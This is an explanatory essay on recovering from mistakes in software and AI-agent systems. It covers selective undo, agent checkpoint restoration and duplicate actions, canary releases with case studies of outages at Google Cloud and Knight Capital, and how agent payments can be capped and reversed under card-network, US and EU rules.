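When people discover a mistake late, they usually want to remove it and keep everything that followed. Programmers call this selective undo. *Baseline* (2025), which describes a way of versioning data, defines the goal as the state that would have resulted if the undone operation had never occurred but all the later ones had. Deleting the operation from the history isn't enough, because later operations may depend on it. If someone has since overwritten the same value, the undo should have no effect.

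Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built a system of this kind for people who run email servers. A program in front of the server logs every user request before the server handles it. If the operator misconfigures the spam filter and the server loses mail for a day, recovery takes three steps:

1. **Rewind.** The system returns all stored data to a point before the mistake.
2. **Repair.** The operator corrects the filter, or changes anything else that needs it.
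3. **Replay.** The system runs the logged requests again on the repaired server, so the lost mail arrives and users' own changes return.

The log records what users asked for, such as "delete this message", rather than the resulting data, because replaying that data would bring the damage back.

Replay can contradict what people have already seen. A message that a user read yesterday may disappear because the corrected filter removes it. The system compares the output of each replayed request with the original output. If a message or folder is missing or different, it leaves an apology and an explanation in the user's mailbox. It ignores messages that appear for the first time, since those are usually the point of the repair.

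People may also have acted on what they saw. If a user deleted a message after reading it and the replayed message has different contents, the system cancels the deletion and tells the user, who can decide again. Outside senders are harder to deal with. Once the server has told a sender that delivery failed, the replay must not deliver the message, because the sender may already have found another way to reach the person. Brown and Patterson therefore sent a provisional failure notice immediately and delayed the final one, typically by four hours, to give the operator time to fix the server.

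Replay also takes longer the older the mistake is. In a test with 10,000 simulated users, the system replayed requests about 1.3 times as fast as they had arrived at peak load. A day of such traffic would take more than 18 hours to replay, during which users could only read their mail. A 120 GB disk would hold an estimated three weeks of history for that many users.

The shop could use the same method if it had logged its customers' requests. The owner would restore the database, remove the faulty script and replay every order since. But the replay would have to skip the card payments, or each customer would pay twice.

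### Rerunning only what the mistake touched

*Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes Retro, a system that records which programs read and wrote which files. To remove an unwanted action, Retro restores the files that the action changed and reruns only the later programs whose input is now different. If the part of a file that a program used is the same as before, Retro keeps that program's results.

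Retro was designed to recover from break-ins, but its method also suits ordinary mistakes. In one test, an intruder changed some database records, and a legitimate user later ran a script that updated others. Retro restored the old database and reran the script, which kept the user's updates. Six of the ten scenarios needed no help from a person. In two, someone had to confirm that a login session belonged to the intruder, and in the other two, someone had to redo work by hand.

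Retro handles output that people have already seen much as the email system does. If a command would now print something different on a user's screen, Retro emails the user a comparison of the old and new text. If a program would now send different network traffic, Retro stops and lets the administrator ignore the difference, send the new traffic, or resolve the conflict by hand.

Retro's tests also suggest that the age of a mistake matters less than the amount of later work connected to it. Repairing a small change took 0.3 seconds with a short log and 4.7 seconds with a log 10,000 times larger, mostly of unrelated work. But a far-reaching change that goes unnoticed for long would force Retro to rerun large parts of the system and leave many conflicts for a person to resolve. Disk space also limits how far back Retro can repair. A 2 TB disk could hold about a year of history for a conference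 website, but only two weeks for a machine that compiled software nonstop.

Researchers have begun to apply selective undo to agents. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a method that traces which claims and actions relied on a faulty memory, keeps those with independent support and reruns the affected steps that matter to the answer. The method repairs the agent's own records but cannot undo irreversible effects outside them. *DART* (2026) adds a check before rollback, because software may be able to restore an earlier step even after later steps have committed to its result.

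Agents are also harder to replay than ordinary programs, because a language model may make a different choice the second time. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) restored agents to a checkpoint in 1,735 test runs and let them continue. In 68% of the runs, the agent took a different path that could change the outcome. Rerunning the shop's agent from just before the migration could fix the mistake or introduce a new one.

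### When the agent goes back but the world doesn't

The opposite mismatch can also occur, when someone restores the agent but not the world. Zhai and colleagues distinguish what an agent knows from the state of the world. Software can always roll back an agent's knowledge by deleting text from its working context, but it can only partly roll back the world. If the deleted text covers a step where the agent sent an email, its context no longer shows that it did.

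Suppose the shop's agent refunds a customer 100 euros and crashes before it saves its progress. The harness restores the last checkpoint, saved just before the refund. The agent then treats the refund as still due and pays it again.

Changing when the agent saves its progress doesn't solve this. Wu and colleagues set up 96 tasks with payments, messages and changes to online resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the record of it. When the agent acted first and recorded afterwards, 90 of the 96 recoveries failed, typically because the agent repeated the action. When it recorded first, 93 failed because the agent skipped an action that had never happened. The researchers interrupted every task at the worst possible moment, so these figures show that neither order prevents these failures, but not how often they occur in ordinary use. In the 1,735 ordinary test runs, which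 seldom involved outside services, only 2.3% left an outside effect that the restored agent had no record of.

A restored agent may also rely on outdated facts. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a checkpoint contains a list of current employees who should receive sensitive documents. One leaves the company, someone restores the checkpoint, and the agent sends the next document to the former employee. Such errors are more likely when an agent's saved notes use words like "now" or "current state", whose meaning changes after a restoration. The researchers recommend saving exact times and versions instead.

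Developers can't easily tell whether their software repeats finished work when it resumes. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five toolkits for building agents, and no two behaved alike. CrewAI reran completed work, contrary to its documentation. LangGraph didn't repeat finished work after pausing for a person, but it repeated some after a real crash. In another test, several processes resumed the same paused task at once, and nearly every one ran the approved action, although the approval was meant for only one. Khan fixed this with a shared record that lets only one process claim the approval.

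### A record that survives the restoration

Idempotency keys should prevent a second refund, but if the model makes up the key, the restored agent may make up a new one. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated bank that rejected duplicate references. The agent paid twice in all ten trials in which it was restored to a checkpoint just before the transfer, and in none of the ten trials without a restoration. The test was small and used one model, but users have reported related problems in all 12 frameworks the researchers surveyed, including duplicate emails from CrewAI and repeated charges after retries in n8n.

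Their proposed remedy, ACRFence, is a program between the agent and its tools. It records every irreversible tool call in a log that stays in place when someone restores the agent. After a restoration, a second language model compares each new call with the log. It should ignore details that naturally change, such as a reference number or the time, and look at what the call is meant to do, such as the amount and the recipient. There are three possible results:

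| The new call | What ACRFence does |
|---|---|
| Has the same purpose as a recorded one | Returns the recorded answer without running the call again |
| Differs in substance, such as a new recipient | Blocks it, shows the earlier call and requires the agent to start an explicitly separate branch |
| Uses an approval or credential that is already spent | Tells the agent before it makes the call |

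With this in place, the shop's restored agent would request the refund again, receive the bank's earlier confirmation and continue. The agent could still change its plan, as long as it did so openly on a new branch.

Zheng and colleagues have not built or tested ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the model that does the comparing can make mistakes. Some cases look hard even for a good model. If the shop owes a customer two separate refunds of 20 euros, the model might mistake the second for a repeat of the first, and the customer would never receive it. If the connection dropped before the bank replied, the log would contain no reply to return, and someone would still have to ask the bank whether it paid.

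As a simpler protection for payments, the harness could create the key and store it outside the checkpoint, so that a restored agent has to reuse it. This works only with services that check keys, and the shop's mail server probably doesn't. For emails, the harness could keep its own list of sent messages and refuse to send a customer the same notice twice.

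## Can AI-written changes be corrected after they are merged?

Going back to old code is usually easy, because Git keeps it. If the shop's payment repair is faulty, the owner can often deploy the previous version within minutes. That stops further harm, but it doesn't refund customers who were already overcharged or correct the records the faulty version wrote. The total harm therefore depends largely on how many customers the fault affects before somebody notices it.

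Software companies worked on this problem long before agents wrote code. Google's *Canarying Releases* reports that, in the company's experience, most incidents start with a release of new code or settings.

### Releasing a change gradually

In a staged rollout, a team puts the new version on a few machines or in one region, waits, and then extends it to more. A canary release adds a systematic comparison between the new version and the old one. Google's example is a web service whose new version fails on 20% of requests:

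1. Software deploys the new version beside the old one and sends it 5% of the traffic. This part of the service is the canary, and the other 95% is the control group.
2. Monitoring counts errors for each version separately. Across the whole service only 1% of requests fail (20% of 5%), which might pass for ordinary noise. The separate counts show 20% for the canary and almost none for the control.
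3. If the canary's error rate is too far above the control's, the software sends all traffic back to the old version or alerts a person. Going back without waiting for a person is automatic reversion.
4. If the rates are similar, the canary gets a larger share of the traffic and the comparison starts again.

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a shared Google service that automates canary analysis. *Canary analysis* (Davidovich and Chamley) reports that the navigation company Waze estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of all its incidents.

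A feature flag is a setting that turns a piece of code on or off without a new release. The shop could deploy its payment repair switched off, then turn it on for staff, and later for a few customers. Flags help most when a release contains several features and only one causes problems. The team can switch off that feature and keep the rest, as Beyer, Murphy and colleagues (2020) explain in *Google SRE工作手册*, the Chinese edition of a Google handbook on reliability.

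All of these methods need a signal that software can measure. Google recommends signals that customers notice, such as failed requests and slow responses, over processor use, which can rise without causing harm. The methods also work much better with a comparison group. If a team moves everyone to the new version at once, it has to compare, say, Monday with Sunday, and those days differ for many reasons besides the release. Going back also requires the old code to still work, and it may not.

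### How many requests does a canary need?

If a version fails on 20% of requests, there is a 99% chance of seeing at least one error in the first 20 requests. Rarer faults take much longer to find.

Suppose 0.1% of the old version's requests fail, and the new version doubles that to 0.2%. The team accepts a 5% chance of rejecting a healthy version (a one-sided 5% level) and wants an 80% chance of catching the faulty one (80% power). If the team knows the old error rate well, the number of requests the canary needs is approximately

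n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is 0.001 and p₁ is 0.002. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The result is about 8,000 requests.

In 8,000 requests, a healthy version produces eight errors on average and the faulty one produces 16. If the team rejected any version with 13 or more errors, it would reject a healthy version by chance about 6% of the time, slightly more than the formula gives, and the faulty version about 81% of the time.

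How long this takes depends on the traffic:

| Requests that reach the canary | Time to collect 8,000 |
|---|---|
| 100 per second | 80 seconds |
| 1 per second | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 500 per day, all the traffic of a small service | 16 days |
| 25 per day, 5% of that traffic | 320 days |

The shop takes about 480 orders a day, so its checkout is close to the third row. That row is optimistic because sending every order to the new version leaves no control group. If the shop split its orders evenly and had no earlier error rate to rely on, it would need about 18,500 orders in each half, which would take roughly eleven weeks to collect.

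A small shop would probably do better to place a few orders with a test card and then check the first 20 real orders by hand than to generate artificial orders. Google warns against doing the latter carelessly with billing systems, because they may start charging real customers. The manual checks would find a serious fault, but not a doubling of the error rate from 0.1% to 0.2%.

Watching more signals also produces more false alarms. Google suggests watching perhaps a dozen at most. If a team tested 12 independent signals at the 5% level, a healthy version would fail at least one 46% of the time. Engineers who see that many false alarms may start to ignore the canary or switch it off, as people do with permission prompts.

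### Defects that a canary misses

Some defects are too rare for a canary to catch reliably. If a fault affects one request in 10,000, a canary of 8,000 requests has a 45% chance of never triggering it. Even if the fault does occur, one extra error is hard to notice among the usual eight.

Other faults take time to appear. A two-hour canary on the ninth won't catch a mistake in the shop's monthly invoices. Google notes that performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a release at a quiet hour can look healthy until the evening rush.

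Silent faults are probably the worst for an online shop. Suppose the repair treats a genuine second order for the same lamp as an accidental double click. The customer gets one lamp, the software reports success, and the error rate stays the same. To catch this, the owner would need to track a business measure, such as the share of orders the new code discards as duplicates. But a successful repair should also discard some orders, so the owner would still have to check a few of the discarded orders.

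A canary also only limits how many people are affected. Google says its calculation of the impact of a bad release leaves out incidents such as data leaks. If new code emails customers' addresses to strangers, a 5% canary exposes far fewer customers than a full release, but reverting the code can't recall the emails already sent.

### Why data needs an intermediate stage

The canary and the control usually share a database, so the canary can damage records that the old version uses. Suppose an agent changes the shop to store prices in cents instead of euros. The canary saves a 100-euro lamp as 10000. The old code, which still serves most customers, reads this as 10,000 euros and may refund that amount if the customer cancels. Neither version reports an error. Reverting the code makes the problem worse, because the old version then handles all of those records.

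Programmers avoid this by splitting the change into steps that both versions can live with, a method often called expand and contract:

1. Add an empty field for the price in cents. The old code ignores it.
2. Release code that fills in both fields but still reads the old one.
3. Copy the existing prices into the new field and check that the two agree.
4. Release code that reads the new field but keeps filling in both.
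5. After a waiting period, stop using the old field and delete it.

Until the last step, the owner can go back to the previous code at any time, because prices are still stored in a format it can read. After the deletion, going back requires a backup, with all the problems of divergence. An agent told to "store prices in cents" may put the whole change into one pull request. Even if every line is correct, that change could be impossible to revert safely, so a reviewer should ask for separate releases.

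The final version of the shop's own migration only adds a field that marks duplicate charges, which the old code can ignore.

### Google Cloud, June 2025

On 12 June 2025, many Google Cloud services failed around the world, even though Google had rolled out the faulty code region by region. Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, reproduces Google's full incident report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

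The fault was in Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to Google's services is authorized and within its quota. On 29 May, Google added a new kind of quota check. The code crashed if it read a blank field, but it ran only when a certain kind of policy existed. No such policy existed during the rollout, so the code never ran and every region looked healthy.

Two weeks later, someone entered a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed everywhere. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. The new code had an off switch, which the engineers finished rolling out within 40 minutes. One large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, because the restarting programs overloaded the database they depended on.

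The code had no feature flag, and Google concludes in its report that a flag would have exposed the problem in staging. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) reasonably asks how Google can know this, given that the fault didn't appear in production for two weeks. A flag would have revealed the fault in staging only if someone had also tested a policy with blank fields. A flag could still have limited the damage if Google had turned the check on in only a few regions by 12 June, but after two weeks the check might well have been on everywhere.

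Google also plans to spread data of this kind gradually, with time to notice problems. This change seems at least as important, because a staged rollout of code offers little protection when the data that triggers a fault arrives everywhere at once.

The outage also took down Google's public status page, so Google posted its first notice about an hour late. Some customers lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

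Flags can also cause outages. According to Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2025), a configuration change in May mistakenly disabled a flag in the company's service for renting virtual machines. The disruption lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, an American stock broker, lost over $460 million through a faulty release that its engineers tried to revert, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

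Knight was preparing for a new trading program that would start on 1 August. Knight's new code reused a flag that had once turned on a function called Power Peg, which the company had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, Knight moved the code that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function.

From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on eight servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked. Installing in stages didn't reveal the mistake, because the first orders for the new program didn't arrive until 1 August. Seven servers handled them correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer detected when it had bought or sold enough. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

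During those minutes, the engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This rollback made things worse. The old code was still on those servers and the team had left the flag on, so all eight servers could now run Power Peg.

Before the market opened at 9:30 that morning, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, starting at about 8:01. The emails could have warned staff of the problem, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC also notes that Knight had no adequate check comparing the orders that left the system with those that entered it. The shop could use a similar check on its payments and stop the checkout whenever charges outnumber orders.

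Changing the code could not reverse trades that had already gone through. Knight held billions of dollars in unwanted positions and lost $460 million on them.

### Do AI-written changes fail more often?

The Google and Knight reports don't attribute either failure to AI. Companies rarely publish what happens to individual changes after deployment, so it is hard to tell whether AI-written changes need correction more often than others.

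DORA, a Google research program on software delivery, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. Its report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), found that people who use AI more report faster delivery but also more instability. Instability combines the share of deployments that need immediate repair with the share that are unplanned and follow an incident. DORA's 2024 report estimated 7.2% more instability for every 25% increase in AI adoption.

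DORA looked for evidence that faster delivery makes up for this instability by letting teams fix faults faster, but found none. Instability harmed product performance and increased burnout as much among heavy AI users as among others.

The survey measures how much people use and trust AI, not who wrote the change that failed, and it compares different people at one moment. DORA avoids claiming that AI causes the difference. Most respondents (59%) thought AI had improved their code. Both findings could be true if individual changes got better while testing and release systems failed to keep up with the number of changes, which is roughly DORA's explanation. The survey also predates auto mode and most other products that let agents work for hours without approval.

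More recent figures come from companies that sell measurement software. Faros (2026) analyzed two years of data from 22,000 developers and found 242.7% more production incidents per merged pull request at high AI adoption than at low adoption, or more than three times as many. The report, *AI Engineering the Acceleration Whiplash*, cautions that one pull request can be linked to several incidents and that some incidents don't come from a pull request at all.

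Another reason for doubt is that bugs per developer rose by only 54%, according to Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*. Merged pull requests per developer rose by 16.2%, so if these figures describe the same teams, incidents per developer roughly quadrupled. The bugs may have become much more serious, but some companies may also have started recording incidents more thoroughly. DX, a competing vendor, gives a milder picture. It reports that many organizations' failure rates now swing by three percentage points around a 4% benchmark, and that AI amplified this volatility but didn't create it.

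The falling share of reverted changes on Anthropic's Claude Code team suggests that heavy AI use need not raise the failure rate. Still, many organizations have probably had more production failures as they adopted AI, but it is much less clear that an AI-written change is more likely to fail than a human-written one of the same size in the same system. Comparing companies can't settle this, and neither DORA nor Faros followed matched AI-written and human-written changes into production.

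### Amazon's outages

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected many systems or customers, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* adds that less senior engineers would now need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes.

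Amazon disputes most of this. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributes the scale of the outage to its own systems, which let one engineer's mistake spread too far. It also denies introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI.

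NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which every change needs two reviews. This doesn't necessarily contradict Amazon's account, because the rule covers all changes to those systems, not just AI-written ones. Amazon has an interest in defending its AI tools, and GeekWire reports that it had already rebutted an earlier Financial Times report that the tools caused outages in its cloud division. But Amazon's account is specific, and Amazon says the newspaper corrected some of its claims. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that AI-written code fails more often.

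A count of failed AI-written changes would miss some outages that AI tools contribute to. An engineer who acts on an AI tool's bad advice, for example, may cause an outage without deploying any AI-written code.

### Which change should the team revert?

Even if AI-written changes fail no more often than others, a team that merges twice as many will have twice as many failures to correct. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the company revised its testing, monitoring and ability to roll back changes in response to the increase. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) predicts a period of instability while testing and change approval catch up with the amount of code.

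More changes leave less time to test each one. Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can distort each other's results. A team that releases 20 times a day can give each canary at most 72 minutes. At 40 releases a day, the limit falls to 36 minutes. With one canary request per second, this reduces the chance of catching a doubled error rate from about 62% to about 45%.

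The team can avoid this by bundling several changes into each release, but bundles are more likely to contain a fault. If each change has a 4% chance of failing, independently of the others, the risk grows quickly:

| Changes in one release | Chance that at least one fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 5 | 18% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 20 | 56% |

When a bundle of 16 changes fails, reverting all of them protects customers but removes 15 changes that may be fine. The team can look for the faulty change by releasing half the bundle, then half of the suspect half, and so on. This takes four more canaries, or nearly nine hours at 2 hours and 13 minutes each. The search is also reliable only if a single change is at fault. Two changes may work separately but fail together, and then the search can point to the wrong one.

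Delay also makes a faulty change harder to revert. If agents have since merged three changes that use a function it introduced, reverting it breaks all three. This is the same divergence that affects restored databases, and it grows faster when agents merge changes all night.

Separate flags let a team switch off one suspect change at a time without a new release. But ten flags have 1,024 possible on/off combinations, and no team will test them all. Somebody also has to delete each flag and its old code once the change is known to work, or a later change may reuse the flag, as happened at Knight Capital.

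## How far can an agent's payments be limited and reversed?

Reverting a change to the shop's code doesn't bring back money an agent has spent. When the agent buys a subscription, the owner can cap the possible loss by setting limits before the payment, and these work even if nobody is watching. The owner may also be able to recover the money afterwards, but this usually requires the agreement of the seller or a bank.

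### From authorization to chargeback

A card payment looks instant to the buyer but has several stages. Suppose the agent pays 49 euros for the first month of the service that detects duplicate charges:

1. **Authorization.** The bank that issued the owner's card checks it and reserves 49 euros. No money has moved yet. If the seller does nothing, the hold on an online purchase typically lapses after about a week.
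2. **Capture.** The seller claims the reserved money. Shops that send goods often wait until they ship, while online services usually capture immediately.
3. **Settlement.** The owner's bank pays the seller's bank, which pays the seller, usually within one to three business days.

What the owner can do about a mistake depends on the stage:

| Reversal | When | Who decides | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
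| Void: the seller cancels the authorization | Before capture | The seller | Almost nobody, though the hold may take days to clear |
| Refund: the seller sends the money back | After capture, for as long as the seller's terms or the law allow | The seller | The seller, who often loses the processing fee too; the buyer waits a week or so |
| Chargeback: the buyer's bank takes the money back through the seller's bank | Typically up to 120 days | The banks, under the card network's rules | The seller, who also pays a fee; the buyer, if the seller contests the claim and wins |

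The cheapest remedy is therefore available for the shortest time. With an online subscription, the seller has probably captured the payment before the owner opens the agent's pull request, so the owner has to seek a refund or a chargeback.

### A 50-euro cap that allows 500 euros

A virtual card is a card number that software can create for a particular purpose. A single-use card stops working after one payment, and a merchant-locked card works with only one seller. Either can also have a spending cap and an expiry date.

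Suppose each card can spend 50 euros in total, but the agent may open ten cards a day. The agent can then spend 500 euros a day, not 50. Even that bound assumes that unused cards expire at midnight. Otherwise the agent could collect 300 cards over 30 days and spend 15,000 euros in an afternoon. With daily expiry, the limits work out as follows:

| Limits | Most the agent can spend in a day | In 30 days |
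|---|---|---|
| 50 euros per payment, any number of payments | Whatever the account allows | Whatever the account allows |
| 50 euros per card, ten new cards a day | 500 euros | 15,000 euros |
| 50 euros per card, one new card a day | 50 euros | 1,500 euros |
| The same, plus a total of 100 euros for the task | 50 euros | 100 euros |

Locking the cards to one merchant makes the money easier to recover, though it doesn't lower these totals. If the agent buys the same subscription twice, the owner can ask one known company for a refund, whereas recovering the same amount from ten unknown shops would take ten disputes.

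A spending limit works only if the total is counted in one place outside the agent and the agent cannot raise the limit itself. If two sessions each read that 40 euros remain and each spend 40, they exceed the limit together. The bank or card program should therefore reserve the money as it approves each payment, so that the second request fails. This also limits the loss when an agent is restored from a checkpoint and repeats a payment, because the earlier payment still counts toward the total.

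An agent can also commit the shop to owing more than the payment cap. If the plan costs 49 euros a month and has a one-year contract, the agent has committed the shop to 588 euros. A single-use card would block the second month's charge, but the shop might still owe the money. For this purchase, the owner would do better to choose the seller from the agent's suggestions, check that the contract is monthly, and issue a card that works only with that seller and has both a monthly and a total cap.

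### What a payment token proves

A payment token stands in for the card number, so the seller never handles the real one. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a shared token that limits which seller can charge it, how much and for how long. A sample in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* allows up to $10 and expires after 24 hours. The sample has no field for how many tokens the agent may create, so the ten-card problem could return.

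In Stripe's system, the agent sets the maximum amount that a payment token allows. The token therefore proves that the application holding the buyer's payment details let this seller charge up to that amount, but not that the buyer saw the amount or wanted the product. The application can revoke a token at any time, which blocks new payments but doesn't return money already paid.

Visa and Mastercard issue their own tokens for agents. According to American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*, Stripe can pass these on, and they work with any seller that takes agent payments. They are more convenient than a token that works with only one seller, but the owner has to rely more on the other limits.

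### Signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is designed to record the user's consent in a mandate, a digitally signed statement of what an agent may buy and how much it may pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two modes. In the direct mode, the user sees and approves the final purchase. In the autonomous mode, the user approves constraints in advance, and the agent buys something that fits them.

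For the shop, the autonomous mode would work like this:

1. The agent drafts constraints, such as a service for detecting duplicate charges at no more than 50 euros.
2. A screen run by ordinary code, with no language model involved, shows them to the owner for approval. The resulting "open" mandate names the agent's signing key and should expire as soon as the task allows.
3. The agent finds a service, and the seller signs the exact contents and price of the order.
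4. The agent signs a "closed" mandate for that order with its own key.
5. The seller checks the order against the constraints. The company that holds the owner's payment details checks the payment before releasing a credential.

A 60-euro order would fail step 5 regardless of the agent's reasoning. The protocol also bars an agent from using an open mandate for a second purchase unless the first was rejected. But this rule is weak, because only the agent has to follow it and AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. To enforce it, the company holding the payment details would need to keep its own list of used mandates.

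The mandate shows only that the purchase met the constraints the owner wrote down, and the owner may have left out something that mattered. Suppose the chosen service meets the constraints because it costs 49 euros and detects duplicate charges, but it doesn't work with the shop's payment processor. Every signature is valid, yet the owner has no use for the service.

An owner using the direct mode would catch this if they knew what to look for. The mode also brings back an approval prompt, though this one shows the product and price in plain language. Many shoppers seem to want that prompt. Sataua (2026) reports in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* that consumers hesitate to let agents spend their money.

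Visa and Mastercard collect similar evidence. In live European purchases, Visa used a passkey, a login credential stored on the user's device, to link each transaction to a verified user and an explicit instruction. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* describes a record of who authorized the agent, what they asked for and what the agent and seller did. According to Mastercard's *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*, sellers can also receive the cart's contents, the transaction limits and the dates when the instruction was valid.

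Such records should settle disputes about whether a purchase broke a written limit, but AP2's specification does not cover the procedure for resolving them. If the owner regrets a purchase that stayed within the limits, the signed record mostly helps the seller.

### When the agent had permission but chose badly

US law treats a payment made by a thief very differently from one an agent makes by mistake. Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumer accounts, including debit card payments, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes both with official comments.

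Under eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, a consumer whose debit card is stolen and used loses at most $50 if they report the loss within two business days of learning of it, and generally at most $500 if they report it later. Losses can grow further if the consumer ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days. For credit cards, the limit is $50, and under CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, the cardholder owes nothing if someone without authority orders online using only the card number.

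The rules are much harsher when the consumer handed over the card. A comment in CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* says a consumer who lets a relative or coworker make transfers is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the authority given, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Regulation Z has nearly the same comment. So a cardholder owes nothing for a stranger's $2,000 online order on a credit card, but could owe the full amount if the order came from a relative who was told to spend $20.

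Neither comment mentions software, and Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organization. A court could treat the agent as the consumer's tool, in which case the consumer made the payment. Or it could treat the company that runs the agent as the person who received the card. The consumer would probably be liable either way.

Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's analysis, also treats the question between users and their banks as largely settled. Another firm's analysis, Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026), is less sure. It warns that banks may be covering agents' mistakes without realizing it, because Regulation E makes them liable for unauthorized and incorrect transfers.

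The answer might differ if prompt injection, such as hidden text on a web page, tricks the agent into paying a fraudster. A credit card user could then cite Regulation Z's comment that a transaction someone initiates through fraud is unauthorized. The matching comment in Regulation E covers only transfers initiated by someone who obtained the card or account access through fraud, so a debit card user whose agent made the payment itself may have a weaker claim.

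### Disputing the product instead of the payment

Credit cards offer a second way to reverse a payment. Under CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, a consumer can dispute a charge for goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, such as the wrong item or quantity. The card issuer must receive written notice within 60 days of the statement. It then has two billing cycles, and at most 90 days, to resolve the dispute, and the consumer need not pay the disputed amount in the meantime. Regulation E's list of errors for debit payments has no such category, according to the summary in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z*.

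This route doesn't fit an agent's mistake well. If a customer wants a green lamp but the agent orders a blue one, a shop that sends the blue lamp has delivered what the agent agreed to. The rule also excludes complaints about the quality of goods that the consumer has accepted.

In a harder example from Goodwin, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every instruction but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. The regulations don't settle that argument between the user and the company behind the agent. Goodwin expects courts to decide case by case, looking at what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist.

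As a business, the shop would have fewer rights than its customers. Regulation E covers only accounts mainly for personal, family or household use. Regulation Z's $50 limit on unauthorized use generally extends to business cards, but only consumer credit comes with the right to raise against the card issuer a dispute the cardholder has with a seller. Goodwin explains that, for commercial payment orders, state law generally binds a bank's customer to even an unauthorized payment if the bank followed the agreed security procedure in good faith.

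### European rules

Refund rights under the EU's second Payment Services Directive also depend on consent. If the payer didn't consent, the bank generally has to refund the payment by the end of the next business day. A consumer whose card was lost or stolen bears at most 50 euros of the loss, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The directive has no special rule for bad payments made by software that has permission to pay.

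One of its provisions, which could matter for open mandates, lets payers claim a refund within eight weeks if the payment went through the seller, the authorization didn't specify the exact amount, and the amount was more than they could reasonably expect. An owner who approved "up to 50 euros" could hardly argue that a payment of 49 euros was more than they expected. The provision would help more if the mandate had no maximum.

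The directive also generally requires stronger authentication for online payments, tied to a specific amount and recipient. This fits AP2's direct mode better than a purchase where the agent chooses the seller later.

Consumer law probably offers better protection than payment law here. EU consumers can cancel most online purchases from a business within 14 days, without giving a reason. Someone whose agent ordered the blue lamp can return it, but usually has to pay the return postage. Flights, hotel bookings for fixed dates and custom-made goods are among the exceptions, and agents may well make expensive mistakes with travel. The shop's subscription isn't covered either, because the owner bought it for a business. Banks and business customers can also agree to drop several of the payment directive's protections.

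### What card networks have decided in 2026

Most chargebacks are based on card network rules, which can be more generous than the law. Visa's rulebook has included express provisions on agents since April 2026, according to FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*. Goodwin reports that companies offering agent payments must register with Visa, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records.

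According to *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a newsletter from the vendor TinyFish, Visa's rules hold the cardholder responsible for an agent's purchase "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". The newsletter also reports that neither Visa nor Mastercard has a public dispute code for agent purchases. An owner who objects to the agent's choice must therefore dispute it as something else, such as fraud or a faulty product.

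The card networks' payment categories also fit later purchases poorly. FBT Gibbons explains that a cardholder-initiated payment assumes a person is active at checkout, while a merchant-initiated one assumes an earlier transaction with the same seller. When an agent buys from a new seller days after receiving its instructions, the purchase meets neither condition.

American Express has committed to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. This is the clearest protection against authorized but unwanted purchases, although its value depends on what counts as an error. In *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, the payment processor Worldpay considers the split of liability between seller, card issuer and agent company largely unresolved once a dispute goes beyond plain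 fraud.

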